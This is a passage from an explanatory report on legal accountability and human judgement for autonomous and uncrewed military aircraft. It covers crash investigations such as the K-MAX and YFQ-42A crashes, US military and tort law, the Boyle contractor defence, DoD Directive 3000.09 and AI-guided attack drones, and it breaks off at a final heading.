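Canada deals with the same tension in civil aviation by publishing the findings but keeping them separate from blame. *Collision with water* (2024), the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's report on the crash of a crewed K-MAX, opens by stating that the board does not assign fault or determine liability, and Canadian law forbids reading the board's findings as doing so. A narrower US statute on military crashes bars courts from considering the accident investigators' opinion about the cause as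 evidence, so a bereaved family usually has to prove the cause again with its own experts.

Removing the crew changes what the privilege protects. With two pilots aboard, much of the evidence is in their memories, but on an uncrewed flight most of it is in logs, which are factual material and therefore available to the legal investigation. Investigators would still need testimony to learn why the sergeant trusted the tablet.

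### What the aircraft has to record

Lamoth (2014), in *Why pilots couldn't stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing*, reports that a laptop was collecting flight information aboard an uncrewed K-MAX when the helicopter crashed in 2013, and that the impact threw the laptop out of the left cockpit window. An airliner's flight recorder, by comparison, is armoured and must survive tests that include an hour in a fire of about 1,100°C.

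An autonomous aircraft needs that protection and must also record more data. A conventional recorder stores what the aircraft did and what the crew said. If software made the decisions, investigators also need to know what it perceived and which options it rejected. For the hypothetical crash, they would need at least the following.

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the lidar pick up the cable? | Sensor data from before any filtering |
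| Why did the software choose that spot? | The map, the other candidate spots and the software version |
| What could the sergeant have known? | An image of the tablet's screen, with times |
| Did anyone try to stop the landing? | Commands as sent and as received, and the state of the link |
| Did the helicopter do what the software ordered? | Commands to the actuators and their measured positions |
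| Did someone give the software bad information? | The load weight, obstacle data and lost-link plan entered before take-off |

Unfiltered sensor data takes up the most space, but storing it is practical. A lidar recording a plausible 300,000 points a second at 16 bytes each produces 4.8 megabytes a second, or about 17 gigabytes an hour. Without the unfiltered data, investigators may be unable to tell whether the lidar missed the cable, which would require a better sensor, or the dust filter removed it from the data, which would require a software change.

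Engineers naturally record what the aircraft transmitted, but they can easily forget to record what the tablet's screen showed. A warning can reach the tablet and stay hidden behind a menu. The tablet's clock also has to agree with the aircraft's. A helicopter descending at 3 m/s falls six metres in two seconds, so a two-second clock error could reverse the apparent order of a stop command and the cable strike.

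Even if a log is perfect, the manufacturer may be the only party able to read it. Near Earth describes Captain as deterministic, but even with deterministic software, engineers can replay a failure only if they have the same version and the same inputs, arriving at the same times. The Army should obtain the tools to read logs and replay failures when it buys the kit, because the company has a reason not to cooperate after a crash.

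### The K-MAX in Afghanistan

On the evening of 5 June 2013, a Marine lieutenant and a team of Lockheed Martin contractors sent an uncrewed K-MAX helicopter from a major base in Helmand to deliver food to an outpost. The lieutenant commanded the mission, and the contractors operated the helicopter remotely. It had made hundreds of similar trips.

The team expected a headwind of 15 mph near the destination, but the helicopter met a tailwind, and its 2,000-pound load began to swing in the cargo net. According to Lamoth, who drew on the crash report, the pilots tried to use the "weathervane" effect, in which the wind helps turn an aircraft's nose into the wind, but this did not work. The swinging grew until it brought the $11.1 million helicopter down on the landing zone, where its tail caught fire. Nobody was hurt.

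The first public explanation of the K-MAX crash in Afghanistan came from a Marine spokesman, quoted in KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013), who said that the helicopter was flying to a predetermined location "without the input of a UAV pilot". The Academy of Model Aeronautics' article of the same title (2013) took the autonomous mode to rule out pilot error. This was a mistake, because an operator who is supposed to supervise can err by doing nothing.

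Military investigators later called the crash preventable and found that the pilots had not intervened quickly enough. They also found that US personnel near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report and warned the pilots that the helicopter was out of control. The spokesman's account and the investigators' can both be true if the pilots took over only after the trouble started.

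Quick intervention would have been difficult. A load on a line swings roughly like a pendulum, with a period of

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length of the line and g is 9.81 m/s². With a 15-metre line, chosen for illustration, T is about 7.8 seconds. A correction that arrives half a swing late, after about 4 seconds, can push the load the way it is already moving and make the swing bigger. A remote pilot therefore has to notice the problem, understand it and time the response, all within a few seconds.

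In Defense Update's *Navy, Marines Share Lessons of Cargo UAV Missions in Afghanistan*, an evaluator named O'Connor explained that the military kept a simple display designed for untrained Marines to test that concept, though the highly trained operators "could have handled a lot more control". Evaluators also criticised the lack of a remote switch for turning the helicopter off. Such a switch could matter to anyone approaching a wreck with a turning rotor, though it would not have saved the helicopter in the air.

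### When the machine gets the blame

Investigators sometimes blame a crash on software rather than people. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force, crashed after taking off from a company-owned airport in the Californian desert. General Atomics declined to speculate about the cause in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued that day. Six weeks later, in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), it attributed the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the change after a joint review with the Air Force, and flights resumed.

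The YFQ-42A is a new design, not a retrofit, but the failure is relevant to any cargo helicopter because its weight and balance change with each load. General Atomics did not say where the wrong figure came from. The fault is in the code if the software miscalculated from correct data, but an investigator might call the crash human error if somebody typed in the wrong fuel load. The account is the manufacturer's summary, and it omits what the people supervising the flight saw or did.

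An older Chinook crash shows how hard it can be to establish what a computer did. In February 2007, an MH-47E carrying 22 military personnel through snow, rain and ice in Afghanistan crashed after one of its two engines shut down. Eight people died and 14 were severely injured. According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in the later lawsuit, *Getz v. The Boeing Co* (2011), Army investigators suspected that an electrical anomaly had upset the onboard computer that controlled fuel to the engine. A second investigation, conducted mainly by the manufacturers, concluded that the engine had taken in too much water and ice, and that an automatic relight system might have prevented the failure.

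Both explanations fit an engine that stopped without warning, and in neither were the pilots at fault. But in the manufacturers' explanation the computer was not at fault either, and it turned out that the Army had knowingly gone without the missing relight system. This is a good reason to record a flight computer's internal activity and to have someone other than its maker interpret the record.

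The clearest exoneration involved a crewed aircraft, an MV-22B Osprey that crashed in California in June 2022, killing five Marines. A Marine Corps investigation found that two clutches had slipped and re-engaged suddenly, causing a catastrophic loss of thrust on one side. The Marine Corps said that the crew had made no error.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can be held responsible despite having had limited control over the failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and shields the technology from it.

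Elish drew on accidents including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009, and on media coverage of them. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, the history of the autopilot follows the same pattern, with the focus staying on human responsibility even as automation took over more of the flying. Blame can fall on the operator without anyone intending it, because an operator has a name and a recorded action, while the cause of a software failure may be spread across design choices that many people made over several years.

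Operators do make mistakes, and blaming them is sometimes fair. A reasonable test is whether the operator could see the problem, had time to respond and had a command that would have worked. An operator who ignored a clear warning for two minutes while a working abort button was on the screen would deserve criticism, however sophisticated the software.

The K-MAX operators pass this test only in part. The investigators found that people on the ground should have warned them, which implies that the operators could not see everything they needed to. The weathervane technique also failed when they tried it. But the investigators thought that an earlier intervention would have saved the helicopter, and they criticised people at the landing zone as well as the operators, so the operators did not take all the blame. Still, every cause Lamoth reports is something a person failed to do. An investigator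 could equally have asked why the helicopter kept flying its approach while its load swung more and more violently.

An investigation's findings affect how the armed forces prevent the next crash. If investigators find that the operator should have intervened sooner, the natural remedy is training, which MIL-STD-882 ranks last among the remedies for a hazard. If they find that the software could not recognise a dangerous swing, engineers can change the design.

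The YFQ-42A case is fairly weak evidence against a universal version of Elish's argument. Nobody was hurt, the aircraft was still in testing, and General Atomics had built it and was flying it from its own airport, so blaming an operator would have done little to protect the company. A fixable software fault is also a convenient finding for people who want the programme to resume flying. The Osprey and Chinook findings count against the simpler belief that the military always blames its crews, but they are less informative about how it treats people who supervise from a distance. A fatal crash will be a stronger test if the operator is a sergeant, the software belongs to a company, and the Army wants to keep buying it.

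### Offences open to an operator or commander

Members of the US armed forces are subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice. National Guard members are subject to it only while in federal service, and to state military law at other times. A crash could lead to charges for several offences, which require different degrees of fault.

| Offence | What the person did | Minimum fault |
|---|---|---|
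| Dereliction of duty (Article 92) | Failed in a duty that he or she knew about, or should have | Neglect or culpable inefficiency |
| Damage to or loss of military property (Article 108) | Damaged, destroyed or lost it, or allowed this to happen | Neglect |
| Improper hazarding of a vessel or aircraft (Article 110) | Put a military aircraft in danger, or allowed it to be in danger | Negligence |
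| Reckless operation of an aircraft (Article 113) | Operated or physically controlled it dangerously | Recklessness |
| Negligent homicide (Article 134) | Caused a death | Simple negligence |
| Involuntary manslaughter (Article 119) | Caused a death | Culpable negligence, meaning disregard for foreseeable danger to others |

The offence of hazarding applied only to ships until 2019, when Congress's extension of it to aircraft took effect. Someone or something must have put a wrecked helicopter in danger, but prosecutors still have to prove that a particular person was negligent. Because the offence also covers allowing an aircraft to be hazarded, it could apply to a commander who approved a landing at an unsurveyed field without asking why it had not been surveyed. Deliberate hazarding can carry the death penalty, but a crash caused by poor supervision of software would not normally count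 as deliberate.

Dereliction is the most obvious charge against the sergeant, but the rules for courts-martial distinguish neglect from ineptitude. A recruit who tries hard and still fails to qualify with a rifle has committed no offence. Similarly, a sergeant who looked carefully at the tablet but did not recognise the signs of a cable, having never been taught them, should have a good defence. The case would be much stronger against a sergeant who had learned to check for poles and didn't bother.

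Short training therefore protects the operator from some criminal blame and shifts attention to the officer who decided that an hour was enough. That officer also had a duty, and having followed the approved syllabus is a weaker defense for the officer who approved it than for the operator.

Commanders do not need a court-martial to reprimand someone, remove an officer from a post or suspend a crewmember from flying. A reprimand can end a career, and it requires less proof than a conviction. The Army can also make a soldier pay for property lost through negligence, although it usually limits the bill to one month's basic pay. These measures deserve as much attention as criminal charges because they are much easier to use against an operator whose mistake was trusting the software.

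Military courts have only narrow jurisdiction over civilian contractors, so the company's employees are mostly outside the military disciplinary system. In a mixed team like the one that flew the K-MAX, the lieutenant could face military discipline, while the contractors who had been operating the helicopter answered mainly to their employer.

### Claims against the United States

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim damages from the US government when a federal employee's negligence harms them, to the extent that a private person would be liable under local law. The claimant must first apply to the agency, normally within two years. If the agency denies the claim or does not settle it, the claimant can sue, but a judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The government replaces the employee as defendant, so the bystander's family could not ordinarily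 sue the sergeant for negligence on duty.

Congress excluded several kinds of claim, and the broadest exception covers "discretionary" functions, even when an official abuses the discretion. Courts ask whether a rule left the official any choice and, if it did, whether that kind of choice involves public policy. The exception would very probably cover buying the kit or accepting a known design risk. It would not cover skipping a landing-site survey that a binding rule required, because the official had no choice. The family's best claim would therefore concern the field, and the National Guard's survey requirement would help them more than any argument about lidar.

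The FTCA also excludes claims arising from wartime combatant activities, claims that arise in foreign countries, and claims for harm caused by contractors, who do not count as federal employees. A person hurt abroad by a US cargo helicopter would have to seek an administrative payment. Under the NATO agreement on visiting forces, the host country usually handles such claims, and the visiting state pays 75% of the compensation when it alone was responsible.

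Service members face a separate bar. In Feres v. United States (1950), the Supreme Court held that the FTCA does not cover injuries that arise out of military service. The main argument for the bar is that courts should not question military orders through damages claims. A soldier hit by the helicopter at the landing site cannot sue the government, and neither can a casualty aboard or the family of either. They receive military medical care, disability payments or death benefits without having to prove fault. These benefits are quicker and more certain than a lawsuit, but they don't increase if the Army was careless.

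| Person harmed | Against the United States | Against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian in the United States | FTCA claim, unless an exception applies | State-law claim, unless the contractor defence applies |
| Soldier at the site or aboard | Military benefits only | The same |
| Civilian abroad | Possible administrative payment | Possible claim, perhaps under foreign law |
| Contractor's employee on a base abroad | Mainly insurance benefits that the employer must provide | Possible claim if the manufacturer is not the employer |

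### The contractor defence

The manufacturer is often the only party left to sue, and its main protection comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived the impact when his CH-53D helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach in 1983, but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued Sikorsky, which built the helicopter and now makes MATRIX. He argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, since water pressure held it shut. He also blamed the crash on Sikorsky's repair of a servo in the automatic flight control system.

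A jury awarded $725,000 without specifying which argument it accepted. An appeals court threw out the servo claim because Boyle's father had not shown that Sikorsky's work on the part, rather than the Navy's, caused the fault. Owners of a retrofitted helicopter could also struggle to prove whose work caused a fault, because the Army would maintain one layer and several companies another.

On the hatch, five of the nine justices held that federal law displaces state liability for a design defect in military equipment if

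1. the government approved specifications that were reasonably precise,
2. the finished equipment matched those specifications, and
3. the supplier told the government about any dangers in using the equipment that only the supplier knew of.

The majority based its reasoning on the discretionary function exception. It said that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that a jury that held the manufacturer liable for the government's choice would be second-guessing that choice. Contractors would also pass the cost of liability on to the government through higher prices. The justices sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify whether any reasonable jury could have found that Sikorsky had not met the conditions.

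The majority did not base the defence on Feres, partly because that would have made it too broad. A soldier could never have sued over a standard product, even one that no official had examined. The defence would also have been too narrow, because a civilian could still have sued over the noise of a fighter's engines.

In dissent, Justice Brennan objected that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" by an official who never noticed the defect. He pointed out that the defence would also apply to claims over children killed by a helicopter that came down on a beach. Neither those children nor the bystander in the hypothetical crash had any part in the military's trade-off between safety and effectiveness.

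Later courts took the worry about rubber-stamping seriously. In the Chinook case, the Ninth Circuit required a real exchange between the government and the company, and held that a performance specification alone was not enough. Honeywell still won, because its engine specification explicitly showed that continuous ignition was absent. Army engineers had reviewed the design and knew an automatic relight system was available. The court also found that the Army had approved reasonably precise specifications for the engine computer. Boeing, Bell and Eaton won on the same defence in a trial court after a fatal Osprey crash, as *Determan v. The Boeing Company* records.

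The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) put more emphasis on what the government told the contractor to do. Winston Hencely, a soldier, suffered brain injuries in 2016 when a Taliban operative employed through a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield. The Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision. The court held, by six votes to three, that federal law did not block Hencely's claim, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. It also noted that the FTCA's combatant exception does not itself protect contractors. The case went back to the lower courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*.

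The ruling matters for companies that operate aircraft as well as those that build them. If contractors had flown the K-MAX in breach of the lieutenant's instructions and injured a Marine, the war-zone setting alone would no longer defeat the Marine's claim. The contractors would have a much stronger defence if they had followed the instructions exactly. Justice Alito warned in dissent that Fluor would try to blame the military, and that commanders might therefore be questioned in court about wartime decisions. In a trial over a combat landing, the contractor could easily blame the commander for choosing the field.

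### Software that the Army did not specify

Suppose the Army's contract requires the landing software to avoid wires and land on unprepared ground, but lets the company decide how. The company's engineers choose a dust filter that deletes any group of fewer than six laser points. On the day of the crash, the cable returns only five points, so the filter deletes them.

The first condition is the company's biggest problem. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. State law could still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer could add it without breaking the contract. A contract that only demands "avoid wires" looks similar, because the company could have used a better filter and still delivered what the Army ordered.

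The result would probably change if Army engineers had seen the six-point threshold, discussed the risk of missing thin wires, and approved it because a filter that kept smaller groups would also keep more dust and abort too many landings. The defence protects that kind of trade-off. A general airworthiness release with no sign that anyone considered the filter would be much weaker evidence. A thorough Army safety review of the code can therefore protect the manufacturer from a claim by the bystander's family.

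The court treated off-the-shelf purchases differently, saying that if the government orders stock helicopters by model number, it has no significant interest in how their hatches open. The RUC-60's autopilot, which civil owners can also fit to other Black Hawks, is close to this example. The more the Army buys such products unchanged, the harder it will be for their makers to claim that the Army chose a particular feature.

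The second condition, conformity, is easy to check for a hatch but harder to check for software that changes. If the Army approved a threshold of six and an update raised it to eight, the delivered software no longer matches the approved design. Nor does software with an ordinary bug, since nobody approved the bug. For a learned classifier, the specification may contain only an accuracy target, such as 99% of surfaces labelled correctly. The company could argue that mislabelling the pond on which the helicopter landed fell within the permitted 1%. But an accuracy target describes performance, so the company would be meeting the second condition with a specification that probably fails the first.

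The third condition makes internal test records important. If the company's engineers knew that the filter deleted thin wires and did not tell the Army, the company loses the defence. The court added this condition so that manufacturers would gain nothing by hiding risks. But the condition covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a company that never tested thin wires in dust has nothing to disclose. The court also rejected a rule that could have required a contractor to warn of alternative designs it reasonably knew about. The Army can correct the weak incentive to test by writing the wire tests into the contract and asking for every result.

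Each supplier needs its own defence. In the Chinook case, the families sued the makers of the airframe, the engines and the engine control system, as well as a British company that had designed the computer's hardware and software. The British company avoided liability because the court had no jurisdiction over it. The RUC-60 also combines work from several companies, and the H-60Mx is open to outside developers, so a family that sues only the best-known company may find that another company wrote the filter.

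Even if a company loses the defence, it is liable only if the family shows that the filter was defective under state law and that a better one would have prevented the death. To show this, the family would need the five laser points, which exist only if the aircraft saved its data before filtering it.

### Britain and its soldiers' claims

Britain once had a version of the Feres bar, in the Crown Proceedings Act 1947. Parliament lifted it in 1987 for later injuries, though ministers can restore it in a war or national emergency. British service members can now sue the Ministry of Defence for negligence, and can also claim under a compensation scheme that does not require proof of fault.

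In Smith v Ministry of Defence (2013), the UK Supreme Court allowed claims over soldiers killed or injured in Iraq to proceed, including allegations that the ministry had failed to provide suitable equipment and training. The doctrine of combat immunity still protects decisions made during fighting, but the majority refused to extend it automatically to decisions made long before, away from the battlefield.

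A British soldier hurt aboard an uncrewed helicopter could therefore try to prove that the ministry should have bought a better lidar or trained the operator for longer than an hour. An American soldier with the same injuries could not bring that claim against the US government, and a claim against the manufacturer would depend on the Army having left the decisive detail to the company.

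## Human judgement when the aircraft carries weapons

If the Army arms a cargo helicopter, it can use the aircraft to kill people deliberately, and a person or machine has to choose the targets. The main US rules on that choice are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive sets conditions for designing, testing, approving and using weapons with autonomous functions. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive is internal policy, so Pentagon leaders can change it without asking Congress.

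### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software can still find, track and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and steer the missile.

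Under the Department of Defense's narrow definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. If an operator orders an aircraft to destroy the four tanks parked beside a bridge, the aircraft is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator orders it to destroy any T-72 in the valley, it is acting as an autonomous weapon, even if those four tanks are the only T-72s there.

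Missiles that find their target after launch are harder to classify. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. Suppose a missile flies for 40 seconds towards a truck moving at 15 m/s, then searches a circle with a radius of 300 metres around the truck's last known position. The truck can travel 600 metres in that time, so it may have left the circle and a bus may have entered it. If the crew launches from closer and the flight takes 10 seconds, the truck can move only 150 metres and will still be inside the circle. The claim that a person selected the target is much weaker in the first case, even though the missile is the same.

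### Arming a cargo helicopter

The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, however autonomous they are. The hypothetical cargo flight is therefore exempt from all its requirements, including those on operator training and screen design described below. A crash that kills a bystander is also not a use of force under the directive.

The exemption ends when the helicopter becomes an armed platform, but most ways of arming it would not make it an autonomous weapon. The examples here are invented, except for the launch tubes, which an automated Black Hawk carried in Michigan.

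| What the helicopter does | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers food | Outside the directive | No |
| Carries rocket launch tubes as a slung load | Outside, because the helicopter cannot fire them | No |
| Launches small drones that carry only cameras | Probably outside | No |
| Fires a missile at a vehicle that its operator has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoots down incoming missiles while an operator can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
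| Fires by itself at people aiming shoulder-launched missiles | Autonomous | Yes |
| Launches drones that search an area and dive on any matching radar | Autonomous | Yes, unless an earlier approval covers them |

One exemption from senior review covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A defensive system can therefore qualify if it destroys an incoming missile, but not if it shoots the soldier who launched it.

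This exemption is also worded more broadly for uncrewed aircraft. Defensive weapons on a crewed aircraft qualify only when they intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, but the Department of Defense did not repeat that limit for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Read literally, the exemption could allow a supervised gun on an uncrewed Black Hawk to attack an anti-aircraft gun on the ground before that gun had fired, and the developers could call this defence. The Army should not rely on the broader wording, which may be an accident of drafting.

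A lost link creates another problem for the exemption. The definition of "operator-supervised" concerns how engineers designed the system, so a weapon may still qualify when its operator can no longer reach it. If nobody is aboard, the safest rule is to switch the weapon off when the link fails, since the Army would risk only a helicopter. That rule is much harder to accept if the helicopter is carrying a casualty.

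The Army is already paying Sikorsky to integrate launched drones, or "launched effects", on the Black Hawk. A drone that starts with a camera can later carry a warhead. The directive bars regional commanders from modifying a weapon without senior approval if the change would take it outside the exemptions. Without that approval, a unit in the field could not lawfully load new software that makes such a drone choose its own targets.

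### What "appropriate" requires

The central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. In 2018, the United States told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that no single level of judgement suits every situation.

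Ship defence is the strongest case for this flexibility. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 m/s covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, and an attacker may fire several at once. A sailor who had to approve every interception could be too slow to save the ship. The captain can exercise judgement earlier, by deciding when to switch the system on and which directions it may fire in. The argument is weaker for a helicopter hunting vehicles over a town, because it can usually wait to fire and many civilians are nearby.

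Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of these weapons. Its criticism of the wording is persuasive, because a rule that can mean almost any level of judgement depends on the people who apply it, and here they work for the department that wants the weapon.

The other duties are more concrete than the central rule. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

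Testing has to continue after the software changes. Suppose an armed helicopter has four states: transit, search, hold and attack. An update then lets it go straight from hold to attack when a lost link returns. Each state has already passed its tests, but the direct transition from hold to attack is new, and an old order to attack might take effect after friendly troops have moved in. Under the directive, such changes may require a new operational test of the whole system.

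The display must be easy for trained operators to understand. It has to distinguish the operator's tasks from the system's, clearly show the system's status, and provide clear ways to switch functions on and off. The armed services must also certify that operators understand the weapon's capabilities and tactics well enough to exercise judgement and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. An hour of training on a tablet may be enough for someone to direct a food delivery, but it is very unlikely to meet this standard.

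It is uncertain how well programmes follow such rules. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with a departmental plan for responsible AI, but GAO found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO also surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The directive requires a monitoring regime to be in place before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding. But some of the ten projects were not weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the survey does not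 show that any weapon broke this rule.

### Senior review and its exceptions

An autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

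At the first review, the officials check the design and plans, including how the weapon limits its attacks in time and area, how it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and how testers will evaluate it. They also need a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they need a completed legal review and test evidence that the weapon, its interface and the training work.

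These reviews do not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, the defensive systems described above, or systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as radar jammers. All of these still need testing, training and legal review. In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews, but the waiver clause does not cover the requirement for human judgement.

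The reviews can also come late. Formal development normally begins only after the preliminary design review, and the Department of Defense does not count tests, exercises or experiments as fielding. A company could therefore show an armed helicopter choosing its own targets at an exercise before either approval. Sending the same prototype on combat missions would count as fielding, which matters because the leaders of Project Agincourt want combat performance to influence what the Pentagon buys.

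### The rules in December 2026

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive and required an annual review of it. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) dated the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September.

No replacement for the 2023 directive appears to be public as of December 2026. On 16 September, almost two weeks after the deadline, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited it for the Pentagon's policy. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide, although the Pentagon could have approved a revision without publishing it.

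The memorandum gives some clues about what a revision might contain. It calls for AI that people can control, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to a human on the loop than in it. It does not use the phrase "human judgment". It also orders national security agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. This would bar the manufacturer of a retrofit kit from sending an update to the helicopter without telling the Army. Gallego asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

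The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg reported in June 2026, in an article that NDTV republished, that the Pentagon had approved the new version in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". But the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

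A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both positions can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the assurance depends on which decisions count as critical, and it does not commit the department to continuing the practice.

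Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator to be in the loop whenever autonomous capabilities are used. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by NOTUS, quotes a defence official who claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive explicitly covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, and it exempts some of them from senior review. For decades, the US Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to detect and fire at incoming missiles by itself once its crew has switched it on.

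More AI could also make targeting safer. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that better-connected systems might catch errors, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and referring anything odd to a person. In that case, the software checks a target that a person chose. But when the software proposes the target and a person presses a button to approve it, the research on overtrust suggests that people will often accept a bad proposal. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress at the hearing Oliverio covered that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, because the person pressing it may lack the information or the time to disagree.

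### A fighter pilot with uncrewed jets

In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, a fighter pilot directs uncrewed jets while flying another aircraft. General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A had both flown by the end of 2025. Air Force officials have repeatedly said that a person will authorise any use of weapons.

The pilot might tell an uncrewed jet to search a sector. The jet reports a contact, the pilot identifies it as hostile and authorises an attack, and the software flies the jet into position and fires. The jet would be a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive because the pilot selected the target, even if the software determined when to fire.

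A semi-autonomous jet can fire well after the pilot authorises it to. If the jet needs two minutes to get into range, a target flying at 250 m/s travels 30 kilometres in that time. The target may turn for home, or an airliner may cross behind it. A sensible design would make the authorisation expire after a set time, and cancel it if the jet lost track of the target, so that the pilot had to decide again.

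In October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone. The flight showed that a pilot could send commands from a single-seat fighter, but it did not involve a weapon. Two months later in Australia, Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. According to Boeing, a crewed fighter tracked the target and shared the data, but an operator aboard an E-7A, which carries a large radar and a mission crew, authorised the shot.

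This division of work is attractive because the E-7A operator does not have to fly and can concentrate on the decision to shoot. The fighter pilot is more like the volunteers who missed most of the automation's failures when they had other tasks. But the arrangement needs a working link to the E-7A, and the enemy will try to jam the link or shoot down the aircraft. According to the public accounts, neither test included a confusing target, a link lost at the wrong moment or an enemy trying to deceive the crew, so the tests are weak evidence about judgement in combat.

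General Atomics blamed the YFQ-42A crash on a weight-and-balance error. Such errors are also relevant to armed flights, because an aircraft's weight and balance change abruptly when a missile leaves one wing. Engineers who arm a cargo helicopter would have to test for this change even if a person always chose the target.

### The last decision in a Ukrainian drone attack

Ukrainian and Russian pilots fly small attack drones using video from onboard cameras. The video often fails near the target, where jamming is strongest and hills or buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Add-on guidance modules are meant to address this problem. Like the kits for the Black Hawk, they are retrofits, but they cost far less. In July 2025 the manufacturer Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 of these modules under a Pentagon contract.

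With a typical module, an attack goes as follows.

1. The pilot flies towards the target and identifies it on the video.
2. The pilot places a marker on the target and commands the module to lock on.
3. Software follows the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it.
4. The drone completes the attack even if the link is lost.

The last human decision is usually the command to lock on. If the pilot locks on from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 m/s, 20 seconds pass before impact. In that time, a soldier may decide to surrender or an ambulance may stop beside the target. The pilot can then call off the attack only if the link still works.

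Under the US definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous because it homes in on a target that its operator selected. Like a rifle bullet or an artillery shell, it can't be recalled, but it may be more accurate. The main new risk is that the software can change targets. If the target truck passes behind trees, the software may pick up a different truck on the other side.

Engineers can reduce this risk by limiting the area the software searches. If a truck moving at 15 m/s disappears for 3 seconds and does not speed up, it can be at most 45 metres from where it vanished. If the drone had to abort unless it found the truck again within that distance, it would not attack a similar vehicle 200 metres away. It could still attack the wrong truck in a convoy.

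A module becomes autonomous when it can find a target that nobody has marked. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, places the boundary at the judgement about the target and uses Russia's V2U drone as an example. Ukraine's military intelligence service says the V2U uses AI to search for and select targets by itself. With such a weapon, the last human decision is to launch it towards an area, perhaps many minutes before it strikes something the launch crew has never seen.

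The two kinds of drone may look identical from the outside. They may also carry the same computer and camera, so inspectors would have to examine the software to tell which one they had. A manufacturer could also turn the first into the second with a software update.

### Legal review of new weapons

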